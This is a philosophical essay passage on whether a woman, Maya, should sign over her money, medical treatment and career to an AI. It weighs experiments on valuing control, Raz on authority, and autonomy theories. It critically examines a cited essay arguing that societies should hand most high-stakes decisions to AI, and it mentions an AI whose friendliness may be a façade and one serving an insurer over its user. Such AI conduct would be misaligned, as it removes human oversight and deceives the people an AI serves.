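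The essay replies that a good life is not just a set of outcomes, because choosing, struggling and learning from mistakes are part of it. This reply combines two claims. The first is that people develop by making choices and stay undeveloped if an AI gives them good results. That may well be true, but development is itself a result, and the critic can ask whether Maya could get enough of it from a few decisions. The second is that directing one's own life is part of what makes it good. Only this claim answers the charge that Maya has ignored results. If a life she decided on is better in one respect than the same life chosen for her, the critic left that benefit out when adding up the results.

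It is reasonable to value deciding for oneself apart from the results, as mountaineers value climbing. A helicopter could put them on the summit sooner and more safely, but they want to climb the mountain, and nobody who understands climbing would say they are confusing the process with the result. A climber with a broken leg in a blizzard should nonetheless get into the helicopter, because deciding for oneself can be part of a good life and still matter less than staying alive.

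The Cosmos Institute essay goes further and claims that gains elsewhere can't compensate for a loss of autonomy. This seems too strong. People accept a general anaesthetic, and let others make every decision about their bodies for several hours, because they want the operation. The essay also suggests that a life with every choice made in advance might no longer be recognisably human. But monks and nuns have lived under vows of obedience for centuries, and even people who would hate such a life can recognise it as human.

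A more modest reply is that deciding has some value of its own, which Maya must weigh against everything else. On her earlier figures, keeping control was worth 50, and the expected value of ceding it was between −2 and 69. If the 50 left out the value of deciding for herself, that value would have to exceed 19 points for refusal to be better across the whole range. She might value deciding that highly, but her preference could also be weaker than that without being a fetish.

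### What people pay to keep control

The defender's claim that people care more about outcomes than about choosing is partly about behaviour, and economists have tested it by letting people give up money to keep a decision for themselves. These tests are hard to interpret, since people may keep a decision because they expect to make more money that way or because they misjudge the risks.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) tested whether people value making a decision beyond the money it earns them. One player could keep the right to choose a project and the effort to put into it, or delegate that right to another player. The first player stated the lowest effort from the other at which she would delegate. At that point, keeping the right and delegating it should have been equally attractive to her, and each amounted to a lottery with known prizes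 and odds. The experimenters later asked the same people how much money each lottery was worth to them when no decision came with it. Someone who cared only about the money would have valued the two equally. Most people valued the delegation lottery more, which means they had been accepting a worse lottery to keep the decision.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) reports an experiment with 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware. In the three main conditions, each participant previewed ten logic questions that she would have to answer and ten that an anonymous partner would. After seeing each question for fifteen seconds, she estimated how likely the person taking it was to get it right. She then made ten choices between $20 if she answered one of her own questions correctly and $20 if her partner answered one of his. If she gave herself a 50%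 chance and her partner 55%, betting on herself meant giving up an expected $1.

People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 50% of the choices. The participants were overconfident, so they would have done so in 56.3% if they had followed their own estimates. They actually did so in 59.9%. Owens and colleagues therefore attribute about two-thirds of the excess to overconfidence and about a third to a "control premium", a willingness to pay for having one's earnings depend on oneself. The premium appeared mostly in close calls. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% if they had followed their estimates. The premium averaged $0.62 to $1.19 per choice, depending on the method of calculation, or 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the choice.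 These figures come from the working paper, and the percentages in the 2014 published version differ somewhat.

Participants varied widely around the average. By the more cautious calculation, 45 of the 69 whose choices fitted a consistent rule placed no premium on relying on themselves, 18 would pay to do so, and six would pay to avoid it.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, found a similar pattern whether people stood to gain or lose money. They too measured how able people thought they were, and concluded that overconfidence could not explain the results. Their participants seem to have known that keeping control was costing them money, which makes miscalculation a less likely explanation.

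There is also some evidence about why people pay. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira compared three possible motives in experiments in France and Japan: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, but only self-reliance made a significant difference. If this holds more widely, it matters for AI because someone who mainly dislikes being controlled by another person might not mind an AI that nobody else controls, but someone who wants to rely on herself would object to it as much as to a human manager.

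A little influence may sometimes be enough. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly affect the result. If Maya would be content to adjust the AI's investments by one per cent, she wants some influence over her decisions more than she wants to make them herself.

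People do not always want control. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* points to equally strong evidence that people sometimes find choice undesirable, and notes that they routinely give up some choice to employers and governments in return for security. Delegating can also spare people responsibility, and *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* weighs this benefit against the loss of control.

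### Why a price is not an endorsement

The defender was wrong if he meant that people never give up money to keep control. But the experiments are weaker evidence about Maya than they may seem. The quiz measured whether people wanted their earnings to depend on their own answers, and the partner never decided anything for them. Bartling and colleagues studied something closer to Maya's choice, because their participants could hand over a decision, but nobody in these experiments gave up authority over the next thirty years. A person who pays a dollar to bet on her own answer might happily let an expert choose her heart drug, or might refuse at any price.

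Overconfidence is also hard to remove completely. In the quiz experiment, the researchers rewarded honest estimates by drawing a probability at random. If a participant's estimate was higher than the number drawn, her payment depended on whether the answer was correct. Otherwise, she got a lottery with the drawn probability of winning. Someone who liked relying on herself therefore had a reason to exaggerate her chances, which would make part of her control premium look like overconfidence. Owens and colleagues think their estimate of the control premium is probably too low for this reason.

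Participants may also have bet on themselves because they knew less about their partners. In one condition, the researchers told them the partner's score on an earlier quiz, how confident the partner was, and how often earlier participants had got the question right. The gap between participants' choices and what their estimates predicted was 0.4 percentage points in this condition, compared with 4.4 in the basic condition, although the average premium for individuals was higher. Owens and colleagues conclude that wanting control is different from disliking uncertainty. They may be right, but this condition had only 26 participants, and a few who repeatedly bet against their own estimates affected the total.

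Even a perfect measurement would show only how much money someone will give up for control. Frankfurt's unwilling addict also pays for his drug, though he wishes he didn't want it. A participant who knowingly gives up a dollar to rely on herself might be glad to be that sort of person, or she might think it a silly habit. To find out which, researchers would have to show people what their choices had cost them and ask whether they wanted to keep acting on their wish to decide for themselves. Maya can ask herself the same question about the drug she chose and the month she spent in hospital.

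## The considered preference to defer to better judgment

Maya has twice sold shares in a hurry near the bottom of a crash. She also put off seeing a cardiologist for fourteen months because she was afraid of what he would say. She might conclude that she handles some important decisions badly and would rather a better judge made them. Her reasons for this preference would be her own limits, such as what she doesn't know, what frightens her and what she can't be bothered to read.

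Other people could sign the same agreement without any such reasons. A man who feels ill whenever he opens a letter from the bank may just want the letters to stop, and a woman may sign because her husband insists. Their difference from Maya would show if the AI started making worse decisions than they would. Maya would want her decisions back. The man would still be glad to be rid of his letters, and the woman would still be doing what her husband wants.

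### Deciding how to decide

Handing decisions to someone else is one of several ways to avoid deciding case by case. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1999), in *Second-Order Decisions*, call the choice of such a strategy a second-order decision, because it is a decision about how to decide. Examples include resolving never to drink before dinner and agreeing to settle an argument by flipping a coin. A second-order decision differs from a second-order preference. Maya's preference to defer might lead her to delegate, but the man with the unopened letters could also delegate, for quite different reasons.

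In his later *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) argues that people should choose the strategy that minimizes the combined burden of deciding, which includes time, money, worry and guilt, and harm from mistakes. He warns that no single scale measures all of this. Rules take a lot of thought in advance and very little afterwards. Flipping a coin takes almost no thought at any point, though it may produce bad decisions. Delegation usually takes little thought in advance and passes the later work to someone else. This can be unfair to a spouse, as when one parent leaves the other to deal alone with a child's drinking. The objection is weaker in Maya's case, because she would not be handing decisions about her savings and prescriptions to a tired husband.

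By this reasoning, the man with the letters could reasonably accept a few more mistakes in exchange for peace if the bank frightens him badly enough. But his preference is to be rid of decisions, and that gives him no reason to look for the best judge.

Sunstein recommends that people consider delegating when they have a trustworthy delegate and some reason not to decide for themselves, such as doubt about their own judgement. He adds that the delegator can usually end the arrangement, and that the delegate's knowing this may be enough to prevent serious mistakes. Maya's agreement takes most of that power away. Sunstein recommends small, reversible steps instead for people who lack good information and have reason to fear consequences they can't foresee, such as Jane, who lives with Robert before deciding whether to marry him. Maya's situation is closely similar, so she could let the AI run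 her savings for two years before she considers giving it anything else.

A considered preference to defer gives her an extra reason to go slowly, because if she distrusts her own judgement, she would still be using it to choose whom to defer to. People can choose well in fields where they would perform badly. Patients can find a good surgeon without knowing how to operate, for example, but they rely on qualifications, complaints and other patients' results. Nobody has yet deferred to an AI for thirty years, so she would have no comparable long-term results to consult.

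### Raz's two conditions

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked when anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, which he revisited in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), is known as the service conception because it treats authority as a service to the people under it. An authority should act on reasons that already apply to those people, and its decisions are supposed to replace their own judgement on the matter instead of being one more thing to weigh.

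Raz sets two main conditions for legitimate authority. The first, the normal justification thesis, is met if a person would conform better to the reasons she already has by trying to follow the authority's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. A walker crossing a bog has reason to avoid the soft ground, and a guide meets this condition if she would avoid more of it by following the guide than by looking for it herself. The second, the independence condition, limits authority to matters in which getting the decision right is more important than making it oneself. Maya could have good reason to choose her own husband even if a matchmaker would choose a better one.

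Money comes closest to meeting both conditions. Maya already has reasons to want enough to live on at eighty and to avoid needless fees. The AI seems to pick funds better than she does, and she loses little by not picking them herself. But the agreement also covers spending. If her brother asks for a loan, the AI might correctly predict that he won't repay it, but she may think it's up to her whether to help him anyway.

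The case for deferring about Maya's treatment is more mixed. When two drugs do the same job and one has fewer side effects, she has good reason to want the right answer and little reason to want to find it herself. The thesis is harder to apply when one treatment would give her more years and the other more energy. The AI can't help her conform better to her reasons unless they already favour one treatment and it can discover which. The independence condition is also less clearly met here, since many people think a patient should make this kind of choice about her own body, even if she makes it rather badly.

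Both conditions are most doubtful for decisions about work. Which job Maya has most reason to take depends partly on what she will care about in ten years, and the job itself will influence that. She may also think, as many people do, that choosing an occupation is more like choosing a husband than choosing a fund. So by Raz's standards, the AI could have legitimate authority over her investments but none over her career, and an agreement covering both would give it more authority than those standards allow.

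The independence condition leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, contrasts Raz with Robert Wolff, who claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Anyone who agreed with Wolff would want to make nearly all her own decisions. Maya can use Raz's conditions to work out what to ask about each area of her life, but not to decide how much weight to give to deciding for herself or to find out whether the AI meets the first condition.

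### Deferring about what to believe

Philosophers have asked a narrower version of this question about belief, such as whether a doctor should simply believe an AI that says a scan shows cancer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that the output of a sufficiently reliable system should replace the user's own reasons. The main argument for this view, which Lange credits to Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing your judgement with its judgement will usually make you less accurate. Maya ran into the same problem earlier, when overruling ten of the AI's drug choices left her with fewer good ones.

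Lange rejects preemptionism because even a very reliable source can miss something that a less expert person knows. He thinks this danger is greater with AI, which rarely shows when it is wrong. A system with an excellent record may also look infallible, so that users assume it has already considered whatever they know.

He proposes that people should defer to a proven system by default and hold back in four situations. For Maya's heart drug, these might look as follows:

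- The question is outside the area in which researchers have validated the system. It has a good record with men over sixty, for instance, and Maya is a woman of forty-four.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated error, such as a habit of recommending one company's drugs.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- Maya knows something that the system probably hasn't considered, such as how often she forgets her evening pill.

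Lange wants checkpoints where people re-examine whether to keep deferring, because somebody has to notice when one of these situations arises. He regards this as a case for human control that doesn't depend on moral or political values, since the purpose of the checks is to catch errors. The checks also maintain doctors' skills. In 2025, he thought few AI systems would easily meet his standard, which requires sustained accuracy in the relevant area, continuing tests of reliability, and some way for users to detect problems.

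Lange describes the AI's output as one reason among others, but under his rule people should defer unless something specific has gone wrong. In ordinary cases this is very close to the view he rejects. The difference is that his user keeps looking for exceptions. This matters a lot in Maya's case, because if the AI consents to treatment in her name without telling her first, she has no occasion to mention the evening pills.

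His account also concerns only what to believe. Maya could believe everything the AI tells her about drugs and still decide for herself whether to take them. To justify giving the AI authority over what she does, she would need a further argument that her own involvement does harm. She might have one, because she avoided the cardiologist for fourteen months without doubting that she ought to go, so better advice wouldn't have helped. Someone who reliably fails to act on good advice has a reason to let another judge act for them.

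### The case for handing over

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that whole societies should defer to AI, eventually letting it make most high-stakes decisions in place of people. Its author, a utilitarian blogger, wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. The essay gives three reasons. First, human evolution wasn't directed at morality, but developers can try to make an AI virtuous, so AIs could become far more honest and compassionate than people. Second, AIs could become much more competent at very hard problems, such as preventing catastrophes caused by new technology. Third, they could make decisions quickly enough to keep up when technology is changing faster than human institutions can respond.

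These grounds apply unevenly to Maya. Speed matters little to her, because her heart treatment isn't urgent and her pension can wait until Thursday. Competence matters a lot, and virtue may matter even more, since she would depend for decades on a judge she couldn't easily dismiss. But the essay's evidence about virtue is thin. It says AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people, mainly because they tend to give more reasonable answers to important questions. Giving a reasonable answer is much easier than behaving well with power over somebody's bank account. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the friendliness might be a façade, and wants strong evidence that it isn't before any handoff.

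The other preconditions are demanding too. The AIs should be good at philosophy, which people could check by asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at it than the best humans. They should be willing to revise their values for good reasons but otherwise have stable preferences, which Bentham's Bulldog thinks current systems lack. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions they are given, and far more intelligent than people before they are given most decisions. They should also have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company, and people should spend a period making the important decisions in consultation with them.

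Bentham's Bulldog compares keeping that last arrangement for good, with humans in charge and AIs advising them, to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which would only make Carlsen play worse. People would also be most likely to veto the advice they most needed. For example, Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people would go on ignoring the suffering of wild animals even if a superintelligent AI told them that it mattered enormously. Maya has a smaller version of this problem, because the advice she ignored for fourteen months was the advice that frightened her.

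The essay is more cautious about reversibility than Maya's agreement. It says an early handoff should include a legal way for people to take power back. But it also denies that keeping power in human hands is obviously safer, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. This is a fair point about societies, but for Maya, refusing is clearly easier to reverse than signing. If she refuses at forty-four, she can normally still sign at fifty, whereas if she signs at forty-four, she may be unable to run her own affairs by fifty. She could lose some money and perhaps some health by waiting, but she would keep both options open.

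### Better by what standard?

The comparison with Carlsen works because chess players agree on what counts as winning. A person who defers to a better judge needs a similarly agreed standard, and it is not clear that Maya has one.

Suppose the AI has to choose between two jobs for her. She scores one 90 for interest and 30 for calm, and the other 40 for interest and 90 for calm. Interest now makes up 80% of what she cares about in a job, and calm 20%. After some years under the AI, those percentages might be reversed.

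| | Value by her present standard | Value by her later standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting job | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 42 |
| Quiet job | 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50 | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 90 = 80 |

If the AI accepts the quiet job for her, it has judged badly by her current standard but well by the one she will hold later, and its intelligence doesn't determine which standard we should use.

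If Maya defines the better judge as the one whose decisions lead to better results, she has to estimate those results to know whom to defer to. She turned to her preference about who decides because she couldn't estimate them, so this definition leaves her with the same problem. She could instead define the better judge as the one with the better record, but the AI's record comes from before the change she is worried about, and it covers separate questions that people scored by standards they already had.

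Much research on trust in AI tries to get people to trust a system exactly as much as it deserves. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that this makes sense in what decision theorists call a small world, where the options, possible outcomes and goals are all known, but less sense in a large world, where some of these are unknown or still changing. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which of two paths to take. It correctly recommends the shorter path, but length was only part of what mattered. The path has no trees, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures his head. Benk and Sokol add that when an AI changes its user's preferences, it also changes the standard by which the user judges whether it deserves trust.

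This objection is stronger against a preference to defer than against a preference for self-government. Maya can want to decide for herself without believing anything about how good the AI is. If she wants the better judge to decide, she also has to believe that the AI is the better judge, and she can't get that belief from her preference.

She does have one good answer, which is that her own record also comes from before the transformation. Bentham's Bulldog argues that human values will change greatly over long periods whoever is in charge, so changing values can't count only against AI. Within a single life, too, Maya at seventy-four will probably want different things from Maya at forty-four even if she never signs, and she has no record of deciding well for that older woman. This makes the comparison fairer but not equal. If she keeps control, her decisions can change along with her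 values because she will still be the one deciding, whereas an AI in charge may have helped to cause the change.

### Testing judgement in small matters

We come to trust a new colleague with work we have never seen her do by first watching how she handles smaller tasks, such as dealing with a difficult customer. Bentham's Bulldog's demand for low-stakes tests and Sunstein's advice about small steps rely on the same idea. If good judgement is a fairly general ability, Maya can assess an AI's judgement this way without knowing how the next thirty years would turn out.

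The tests could go beyond picking funds. She might write down what she hopes to get from a three-month secondment, then let the AI choose one for her. Afterwards she could ask whether the choice was good both by the standard she wrote down and by the one she holds now. An AI that often meets both standards has shown some skill at handling change, though only small change. She could also look at how it decides, including whether it tells her when it doesn't know and whether it notices when a question about money is really about her brother. Benk and Sokol favour judging a decision partly by whether the person framed it in a way that represented her goals and used a suitable strategy. They admit that this is hard to accept when things turn out badly, as they did for the injured hiker.

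Such tests give Maya real evidence, which weakens the objection about standards, but they can't reproduce the conditions of the agreement. During a trial she is still watching, still in practice and still able to stop, and all three may affect how well things go. A disastrous secondment, for example, ends after three months. A run of good small decisions is also weak evidence about rare and enormous ones, since an AI that has chosen a hundred funds well could still choose one terrible operation. The most natural conclusion from a successful trial is that she should give the AI a slightly larger one. If she did this for years, she might end up delegating a great deal, with good reason at each step, without ever needing to sign anything that was hard to undo.

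### What Maya would want on reflection

The standard could instead come from Maya herself, if the AI tried to do what she would want after thinking it through. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a similar standard for all of humanity. He suggested that a powerful AI should follow our coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, so far as our wishes would then agree. In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so an AI that understood what he wanted would give him box B.

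Bentham's Bulldog uses a similar example, in which someone is about to drink a liquid without knowing that it is poisonous. She has a reason not to drink it, because she wouldn't want to if she knew more. The essay argues that, in the same way, if we would care about something after careful reflection, we already have a reason to care about it. It also quotes with approval a document describing the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its AI, Claude, to have. Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow a true universal ethics if there is one, and otherwise whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would reach if they grew in ways that people endorse.

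This reply gets a lot right about Maya's case. It rules out an AI that serves her insurer, and one that makes her easy to please and then pleases her. It also explains why she should be glad if the AI overrules her about a drug that would react badly with another she takes. In that case, as in the diamond and poison examples, the person is wrong about a fact and her goal stays the same.

Her choice between the two jobs is different, because more reflection might not lead to a single answer. To know everything relevant about life under the AI, Maya would have to know what it is like, and learning that might turn her into someone who prefers calm. We may get the interesting job if we extrapolate from a Maya who has only read about such a life, and the quiet one if we extrapolate from a Maya who has lived it. For disagreements between moral theories, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a kind of parliament,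 in which each theory gets seats according to how many people would accept it on reflection. A parliament of possible Mayas would also need a rule for allocating seats, which raises again the problem of how to weight her present and later selves.

Yudkowsky's own proposal relies on wishes that agree. Applied to one person, it would let the AI act where all the reasonable ways of extrapolating Maya's wishes agree, and leave other decisions to her. The AI would then handle most questions about drug interactions and probably most choices of index fund, but it might not make any decisions about her career.

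Maya would also need to know whether the AI had extrapolated her correctly. She can't check by reflecting for herself, because the AI is supposed to be better at this than she is. Bentham's Bulldog faces the same problem about moral truth, and answers that we should first satisfy ourselves that the AI is good at philosophy and then ask it. People generally treat experts this way, and it is reasonable up to a point. But philosophers agree with each other much less than experts on heart valves do, so it is harder to tell who is good at philosophy.

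The reflecting Maya might also want to make her own decisions. An AI that faithfully followed her extrapolated wishes would then hand some decisions back to her. Bentham's Bulldog similarly argues that if the worry about handoff disenfranchising people is sound, AIs that reason better about morality would recognise this and act accordingly. They might, but Maya would still be relying on the AI to determine how much she gets to decide, which is unlikely to reassure someone who cares about having the last word.

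### What people choose to delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered one task from each of nine areas of life and said how much of it an AI should do if it could do the whole task. People chose "the entire amount" in 17.0% of answers about personal finance, 11.1% about work and 10.4% about medicine and physical health. These are the three areas in Maya's agreement. The order roughly matches what Raz's conditions suggested about money, but not the contrast they suggested between treatment and work.

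Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of wanting it to do more. People wanted less automation when they worried that it would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling. In written answers, many described an AI that would do much of the work while they approved the important steps. Wheeler and colleagues emphasize this pattern, but only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept approval, choice or a veto for the human. The figure may be low partly because the question asked how the AI should do the task, not who should make the final decision. The tasks were also much smaller than anything in Maya's agreement, so wanting an AI to do all the work of booking a doctor's appointment, for example, doesn't imply being willing to let it consent to surgery.

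Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, looked more directly at the difference between advice and action. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers discussing everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. One adviser recommended the option the person's values seemed to favour but gave reasons based on a competing value. The second appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person on both. When people chose an adviser to consult about a dilemma, they most often chose the second (40% of choices), which shared their values but disagreed with their expected decision.

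When the researchers described new tasks, preferences shifted towards the adviser that matched people on both. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices when the AI would only be consulted and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. This is a problem for the view that people generally want to defer to better judgement, because a person with that preference should be willing to let a trusted judge act against her own first opinion. Many of these participants seemed to welcome disagreement as long as they kept the decision. But the tasks were hypothetical, and nobody had shown the participants that any of the advisers judged better than they did.

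*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which some of the decisions were real. More than 5,600 people could choose between a donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would buy vitamin supplements for seven, or they could delegate the choice. Depending on their group, the delegate was either an AI or another participant. In the second and larger experiment, most people kept the decision, but more delegated it when the delegate was an AI (27.8%) than when it was a human (18.3%).

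In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI explained that it would make a better decision. The researchers had told them nothing about how good the AI was, which makes this look less like a considered preference to defer. In the second experiment, people whose delegate was an AI rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was imaginary. When the delegate was a human, people's ratings of AI were the same in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people raise their opinion of AI when this helps them justify passing on a responsibility they don't want, which may explain some of the confidence in the first experiment. The difference in ratings is small, and it can't show that any particular person's confidence was insincere.

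Maya's preference to defer depends on her belief that the AI judges better, and she has more motive to believe this when she is dreading a decision. To check whether dread is affecting her belief, when she has no appointment coming up she could write down how good she thinks the AI is at choosing treatments, and compare that with what she thinks in the cardiologist's waiting room.

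## Whether a person who chooses to be governed by AI still governs themselves

Maya compares what she wrote about the AI in a quiet month with what she thinks of it in the cardiologist's waiting room. The two match, so dread is probably not behind her confidence. She wants the better judge to decide, wholeheartedly in Frankfurt's sense, and she signs. Six weeks later the AI accepts a job for her with the parks department. Her brother says she no longer runs her own life. She answers that she does, because she decided to run it this way.

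Philosophers disagree in much the same way about people who choose to live under someone else's authority. Some would side with Maya because she chose freely and still stands by her choice, and others with her brother because she no longer makes the decisions.

### How she chose

Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) gives Maya her best defence. Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and values, and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences. The reflection must also be the person's own, not the product of hypnosis, manipulation or lies. These conditions limit how someone comes to a way of life, not which one it is, so a person who wants the discipline of a monastery or an army can be as autonomous as one who answers to nobody.

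Philosophers call this a procedural account. Maya would fail its test if a salesman had hidden the notice period from her, or if the AI had spent a year frightening her about her savings. She passes if she understood the agreement and thought hard about why she wanted it, regardless of what her brother thinks.

Much of the debate concerns an imaginary wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and tends not to form interests or ideals of her own. Nobody forces her, and she is proud to serve him. Knutzen (2020) explains in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* that Dworkin's view implies she is autonomous if she freely chooses this. In support of this view, Knutzen mentions that the wife's autonomy might explain why her life, though perhaps unfortunate, doesn't call for outsiders to step in the way slavery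 or brainwashing does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives neutrality between ways of life as another reason. If people who freely choose to live under strict authority, such as nuns and soldiers, can't count as autonomous, then "autonomous" becomes a label for lives a particular theorist approves of.

The procedural account gives less support to long commitments. Dworkin discusses Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. He struggled and ordered the crew to free him, but the ropes served his own plan. Maya might compare her agreement to the ropes, but Odysseus was free again once the ship had passed, and he never concluded, on reflection, that the ropes had been a mistake. If Maya reaches that conclusion about the agreement in year eight, she can no longer say that she governs herself by living under it, because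 her defence depends on her still endorsing it, and having signed it years earlier is not enough.

### Who is in charge afterwards

Marina Oshana (1998), in *Personal Autonomy and Society*, objects that on accounts like Dworkin's, autonomy depends only on what goes on inside a person's head. She imagines a man who wants to be a slave, has thought about it, and is content. Even if his master treats him kindly, the master decides where he lives and what work he does, and could decide differently tomorrow. The slave's endorsement changes how he feels about this but gives him no say in it, so Oshana denies that he is autonomous.

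Oshana's monk is a harder case. He enters his order freely, out of faith, and then obeys his superiors in everything important. Nobody mistreats him, and he may be living exactly as he should. Oshana still thinks he has given up his autonomy, because she doesn't think controlling one's motives is enough to control one's life. Her account is called substantive because it sets requirements for a person's actual situation. The person must have real options and be able to pursue goals that differ from those of the people with power over them.

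Maya resembles the monk more than the slave, since nobody can beat or sell her. But she can't refuse the parks job, and if the AI decided next year that she should move to another city for work, she couldn't easily refuse that either. Her brother could grant everything she says about her reflection and still point out that she doesn't decide where she works.

His worry is different from the worry that Maya will lose the ability to run her life. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes two ways in which a person's social circumstances can matter to her autonomy. They can help cause it, as a good school does, or they can be part of what autonomy is. A fading ability to manage money is a causal problem, and regular practice might prevent it. For Oshana the problem is constitutive, because Maya stopped being in charge of her money on the day the agreement took effect,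 even though she was as good with money as she had ever been.

Critics worry that this view invites paternalism. If Maya isn't autonomous, her brother may conclude that he needn't respect what she says and can ask a court to cancel the agreement for her own good. *Defending Relational Autonomy* (Humphries 2025) defends Oshana against such charges. One good reply uses the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's distinction between basic autonomy and autonomy as an ideal. Basic autonomy is the status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, and it protects her against paternalism. Maya keeps that status after she signs, so her family may not ignore her wishes even if she lacks control over her career. Oshana also allows that other values can outweigh our commitment to autonomy, so Maya might be right to give it up.

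Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify when Maya is supposed to be autonomous. A woman who freely sells her house acts as its owner when she signs the contract but no longer owns it afterwards. Similarly, Maya can govern herself when she chooses to sign but not during the next thirty years. Dworkin's conditions fit the moment of choice very well, while Oshana's fit the years that follow. Dworkin could reply that Maya's continuing endorsement keeps the later years autonomous too, but being happy with a sale doesn't make the seller still the owner.

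### Whether she can answer for it

Andrea Westlund's "Selflessness and Responsibility for Self" (2003) offers a test that lies between these accounts. Westlund asks whether a deferential person still holds herself answerable for the commitments that guide her. If someone asks Hill's wife why she lives as she does, she may be ready to explain her reasons, perhaps religious ones, and take objections seriously. Or she may only be able to say what her husband thinks, and be baffled that anyone wants to know what *she* thinks. Westlund would call the first woman autonomous but not the second, even though they live the same way.

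The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists excessive deference among its "hard cases" because feminists disagree over whether it shows a lack of autonomy. Westlund's test helps by distinguishing deferential people who are autonomous from those who are not. Like Dworkin, she does not require an autonomous person to live any particular kind of life. She also considers the person's relation to others, as Oshana does, but looks for a readiness to answer them rather than for power or independence.

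Maya would probably pass Westlund's test in her first year under the AI. When a friend asks why she took the parks job, she can't give the AI's reasons as her own, but she can explain why she lets it decide. She distrusts her own record, and the AI did well in its trials. If the friend points out that the trials were short, she feels she owes him a reply. Ten years later, she might answer the same question with "that's what it decided" and not see what else there is to explain. She would then fail the test, even though she had stayed content and nobody had changed the agreement.

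An AI complicates the test because it can write the answers. Maya could ask it why she should keep deferring to it, then repeat its well-written answer to her friend. Westlund is interested in a disposition, so fluent answers aren't enough. A better sign would be whether a good objection ever bothers Maya.

Even a sincere readiness to answer has limited use to someone who can't act on her conclusions. Suppose the friend convinces Maya that the agreement was a mistake. Having ceded control, she is like a voter who admits she chose the wrong government but has to wait decades for the next election. Passing Westlund's test shows that she still has a view of her own about how she lives, but not that this view has any effect.

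### Sovereignty and non-alienation

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), David Enoch argues that "autonomy" covers two concerns, sovereignty and non-alienation. A person has sovereignty when she has the last word on her own affairs, while her life is non-alienated when it fits her deep commitments, whoever arranged it.

Schwan, in *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters* (2021), adapts some of Enoch's examples to show that a person's commitments and their right to decide can matter separately. Pat and Chris both arrive unconscious at an emergency room, each needing a blood transfusion to survive. Pat would happily accept one, but Chris is a Christian Scientist whose convictions forbid it. Neither can decide anything, but there is more reason to give blood to Pat than to Chris because of what each cares about. In another pair of cases, Sally and Hugo are equally committed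 to the same low-carb diet. A colleague who is picking up lunch texts them to ask what they want, and Sally asks for the salad while Hugo asks for the sandwich. The colleague has reason to bring Hugo the sandwich, even though it suits his commitments worse, because his lunch is up to him.

Maya's life under the AI, and her life without it, could go well or badly by either measure:

| | Fits her deep commitments | Doesn't fit them |
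|---|---|---|
| Maya has the last word | She turns down a promotion to keep work she loves | She sells her shares in a panic |
| The AI has the last word | It finds her work that she comes to love for reasons she already had | It keeps her in a dull job because her insurer likes calm customers |

An AI that knew Maya's commitments well enough could keep her life in line with them, preserving her non-alienation, while ending her sovereignty over her money, treatment and work. Its decisions might even fit her commitments better than her own do. Maya cares about looking after her health, but for fourteen months her decisions didn't reflect that.

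Dworkin's verdict on Maya is easiest to accept if self-government means non-alienation, and Oshana's if it means sovereignty. Dworkin's view isn't exactly about non-alienation, because he requires reflection, and a life can fit commitments that a person has never examined. But once we know that Maya's life suits her and that she doesn't have the last word on it, Dworkin and Oshana have no further fact about her to dispute. They can still disagree about whether non-alienation or sovereignty matters more.

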